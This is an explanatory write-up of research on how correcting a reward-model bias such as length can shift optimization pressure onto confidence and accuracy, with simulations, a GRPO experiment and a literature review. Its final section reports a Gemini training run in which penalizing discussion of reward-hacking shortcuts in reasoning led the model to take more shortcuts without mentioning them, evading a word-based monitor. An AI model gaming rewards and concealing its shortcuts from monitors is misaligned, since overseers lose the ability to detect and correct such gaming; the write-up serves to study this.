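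The choice of audit responses can reverse the direction of a correction. In one of the paper's simulations, the score also contained $\ell + \ell^2$. Audit responses with an average length of 0 gave a reliance of 1, while responses with an average length of −1.5 gave a reliance of −1.4, so the second correction added a reward for length. The starting policy, original score and true reward were the same in both cases, but the first correction lowered the true reward by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14.

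### An example with length and confidence

Substitution can occur even when a correction works perfectly on every distribution. Suppose a reward model scores length plus expressed confidence, $r = \ell + k$. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference policy's answers. Longer answers contain more hedging, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. The correction for length leaves $r' = k$, and because the score is linear, this removes the dependence on length everywhere.

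By the covariance identity, optimization shifts the average of each normally distributed feature by $1/\beta$ times its covariance with the score. With $1/\beta = 2$, the averages after training are:

| Score | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $\ell + k$ | +1 | +1 |
| Corrected, $k$ | −1 | +2 |

The weight on confidence is 1 in both rows, but confidence rises twice as much under the corrected score. Under the original score, the reward for length held confidence down because long answers hedge more. Answers also become shorter than the reference policy's, although the corrected score doesn't penalize length.

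In this Gaussian setting, subtracting $g\ell$ from the score changes the average of any feature $f$ by

$$-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f,\ell)$$

For instance, if accuracy has a correlation of +0.25 with length, the correction lowers average accuracy by 0.5, even if the reward model is blind to accuracy.

### Why an audit can't identify the outcome

The paper classifies corrections by what happens to the true reward and to the unwanted features other than the corrected one:

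| Change in true reward | Other unwanted features stay put | Another unwanted feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No score computed on the audit distribution can tell these outcomes apart in general. The proof constructs cases in which the audit is identical but the outcomes differ. Suppose a reward model scores $\ell + k + a$, where $a$ is accuracy, and accuracy is all that readers care about. In the audit, the three features are independent with variance 1, and the correction subtracts $\ell$. Developers then train five different starting policies against the corrected score, again with $1/\beta = 2$. The policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features:

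| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Effect on confidence | Effect on true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

All five developers have the same audit responses, with the same features, original scores, corrected scores and true rewards, so any number they calculate from this data will be the same, whether it is ranking accuracy, a win rate or the correlation between score and true reward. Knowing the true reward of every audited response doesn't help them predict the outcome, because that depends on which responses the policy will produce. The main accuracy scores of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are calculated from this same kind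 of data. The paper also cites a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO.

The theorem applies only when the audited responses differ from those of the starting policy. An auditor who samples from the starting policy and knows $\beta$ can estimate the outcome with or without the correction by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ or $e^{r'/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimization favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces. The theorem therefore rules out certifying a correction for every policy at once, but a developer can still make a prediction for a particular policy.

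The paper also proves that one can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and the unwanted features on the policies trained before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, which is in terms of those measurements. In practice, the true reward and a complete list of unwanted features are hard to obtain.

Correcting a feature can also change the scale of the scores, which rankings don't show. Suppose a score is $0.5\ell + k + a$, where $\ell$ is length, $k$ is confidence and $a$ is accuracy, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with accuracy. Subtracting the length term raises the standard deviation of the score from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had been offsetting the other two features. Multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1 doesn't change any ranking, but it has the same effect as weakening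 the KL penalty. If a developer compares policies before and after such a correction, some of the difference may therefore come from stronger optimization and not from removing length.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in real training, the team used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The reward was

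$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, so one of the three settings had no penalty. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 600 steps.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
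| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. The policy's tendency to give in to users showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both.

Answers became 17% shorter and confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, but the policy lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself. The team interprets this as pressure moving from length to confidence, which is plausible because reward models tend to penalize expressions of uncertainty and hedging also uses tokens. But the experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the lower accuracy. Both could be separate effects of pressure to be brief, in which case the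 loss of accuracy would be closer to overcorrection. Penalizing length while holding confidence constant would help distinguish these explanations.

The sycophancy result also shows how hard it is to predict which feature will change. The team separately analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts describing a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. This suggests that a length penalty would favor such endorsements, but the training experiment showed no clear increase in sycophancy. The two tests measured different kinds of sycophancy in different models, so their results don't contradict each other.

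### What published corrections have shown

The team reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the team's own new tests. Twelve others measured the optimized policy and reported an improvement, but not what happened to a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward under an optimized policy. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized policy's answers.

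These figures describe missing evidence, so they don't show that most corrections fail. The corrections in twelve of the works may well have succeeded without moving pressure to another feature. An improvement in true reward is also valuable to readers even if some unwanted feature moved.

The new tests give a clearer example of a correction that looks better in an audit than in use. One published method fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length, then subtracts that curve from the score. Across five reward models, this reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. That correlation pooled answers to different prompts, but a policy can only choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models ended up favoring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation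 was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school math problems, all five favored longer answers within prompts, four of them more strongly than before.

The team then used best-of-N to select answers. On AlpacaEval, the correction lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. On the math problems, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one model. Two of the declines were larger than sampling error. Fein and colleagues' projection method did better, raising the true reward for four of the five models.

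The paper recommends four checks for anyone who claims to have corrected a bias:

1. Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, and report the change in true reward.
2. Report how other unwanted features change in the resulting answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the scale of the scores before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, and estimate the reliance from differences within prompts.

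If the true reward falls, the developer can also try subtracting only part of the feature. If the full correction does harm but half of it improves on the original score, the correction was too large. If every partial correction does harm, the feature may carry real information about quality, as length does when longer answers are more complete. It may also be correlated with a wanted feature in the reference policy's answers, so that removing it lowers that feature too.

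### When nobody measures the harmed feature

These checks can detect movement only in the features a developer tracks. In the training experiment, a developer who measured quality with MMLU and tracked length and sycophancy would have seen shorter answers, unchanged accuracy and no clear side effects. Tracking confidence would have revealed a change of 4 points. The large loss of accuracy appeared only in a test with open-ended questions.

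A harmful correction can pass the developer's checks if the quality measure has a blind direction. Suppose readers value clarity plus three times accuracy, as in the earlier examples, but the developer's quality measure covers only clarity. In the reference policy's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with clarity and +0.5 with accuracy. With $1/\beta = 2$, subtracting one point of reward per unit of length raises clarity by 1 and lowers accuracy by 1. The true reward changes by $1 - 3 = -2$, but the developer's measure rises by 1. If no tracked unwanted feature changes, the developer will count the correction as a success. The quality measure has the same blind direction as a reward model that ignores accuracy, so testing on the optimized policy's answers doesn't reveal the problem.

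Tracking more features reduces this risk but increases false alarms. The paper's practical version of the classification counts a correction as redirecting pressure if any tracked feature moves by more than its margin of error. With 20 independent features and a 5% error rate for each, at least one would appear to move by chance 64% of the time. The team accepts these false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The classification also uses only averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and overly hesitant on the rest.

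For these reasons, the paper says a passed test can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel". That is still useful when the panel includes the features a correction is most likely to affect, such as confidence after a length penalty. It gives much less assurance about qualities that are hard to check, such as whether a long answer contains subtle factual errors.

### A penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

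Pressure can also move from a visible form of a behavior to a hidden one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

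Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking, fell by 61% over the run. But solution characteristics associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

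The 61% figure is little help in estimating the number of shortcuts. If the solution characteristics are a good guide, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number discussed openly fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even as shortcuts became more common.

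As with the length penalty, the targeted feature declined and the problem appeared somewhere else. A penalty based on written reasoning can't detect a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention, so a model can avoid the penalty by staying silent and still get any reward the shortcut brings. The Google case differs in that open and silent shortcuts are two forms of the same behavior, whereas length and confidence are separate features of an answer. Mentioning a shortcut is also useful evidence for developers, unlike excess length, which was a fault that the reward model had overrated. The penalty made that evidence less reliable.

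This makes the damage harder to detect than in the length experiment, where an ordinary test of the answers revealed the lower accuracy. To find silent shortcuts, developers have to examine the solutions themselves. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.
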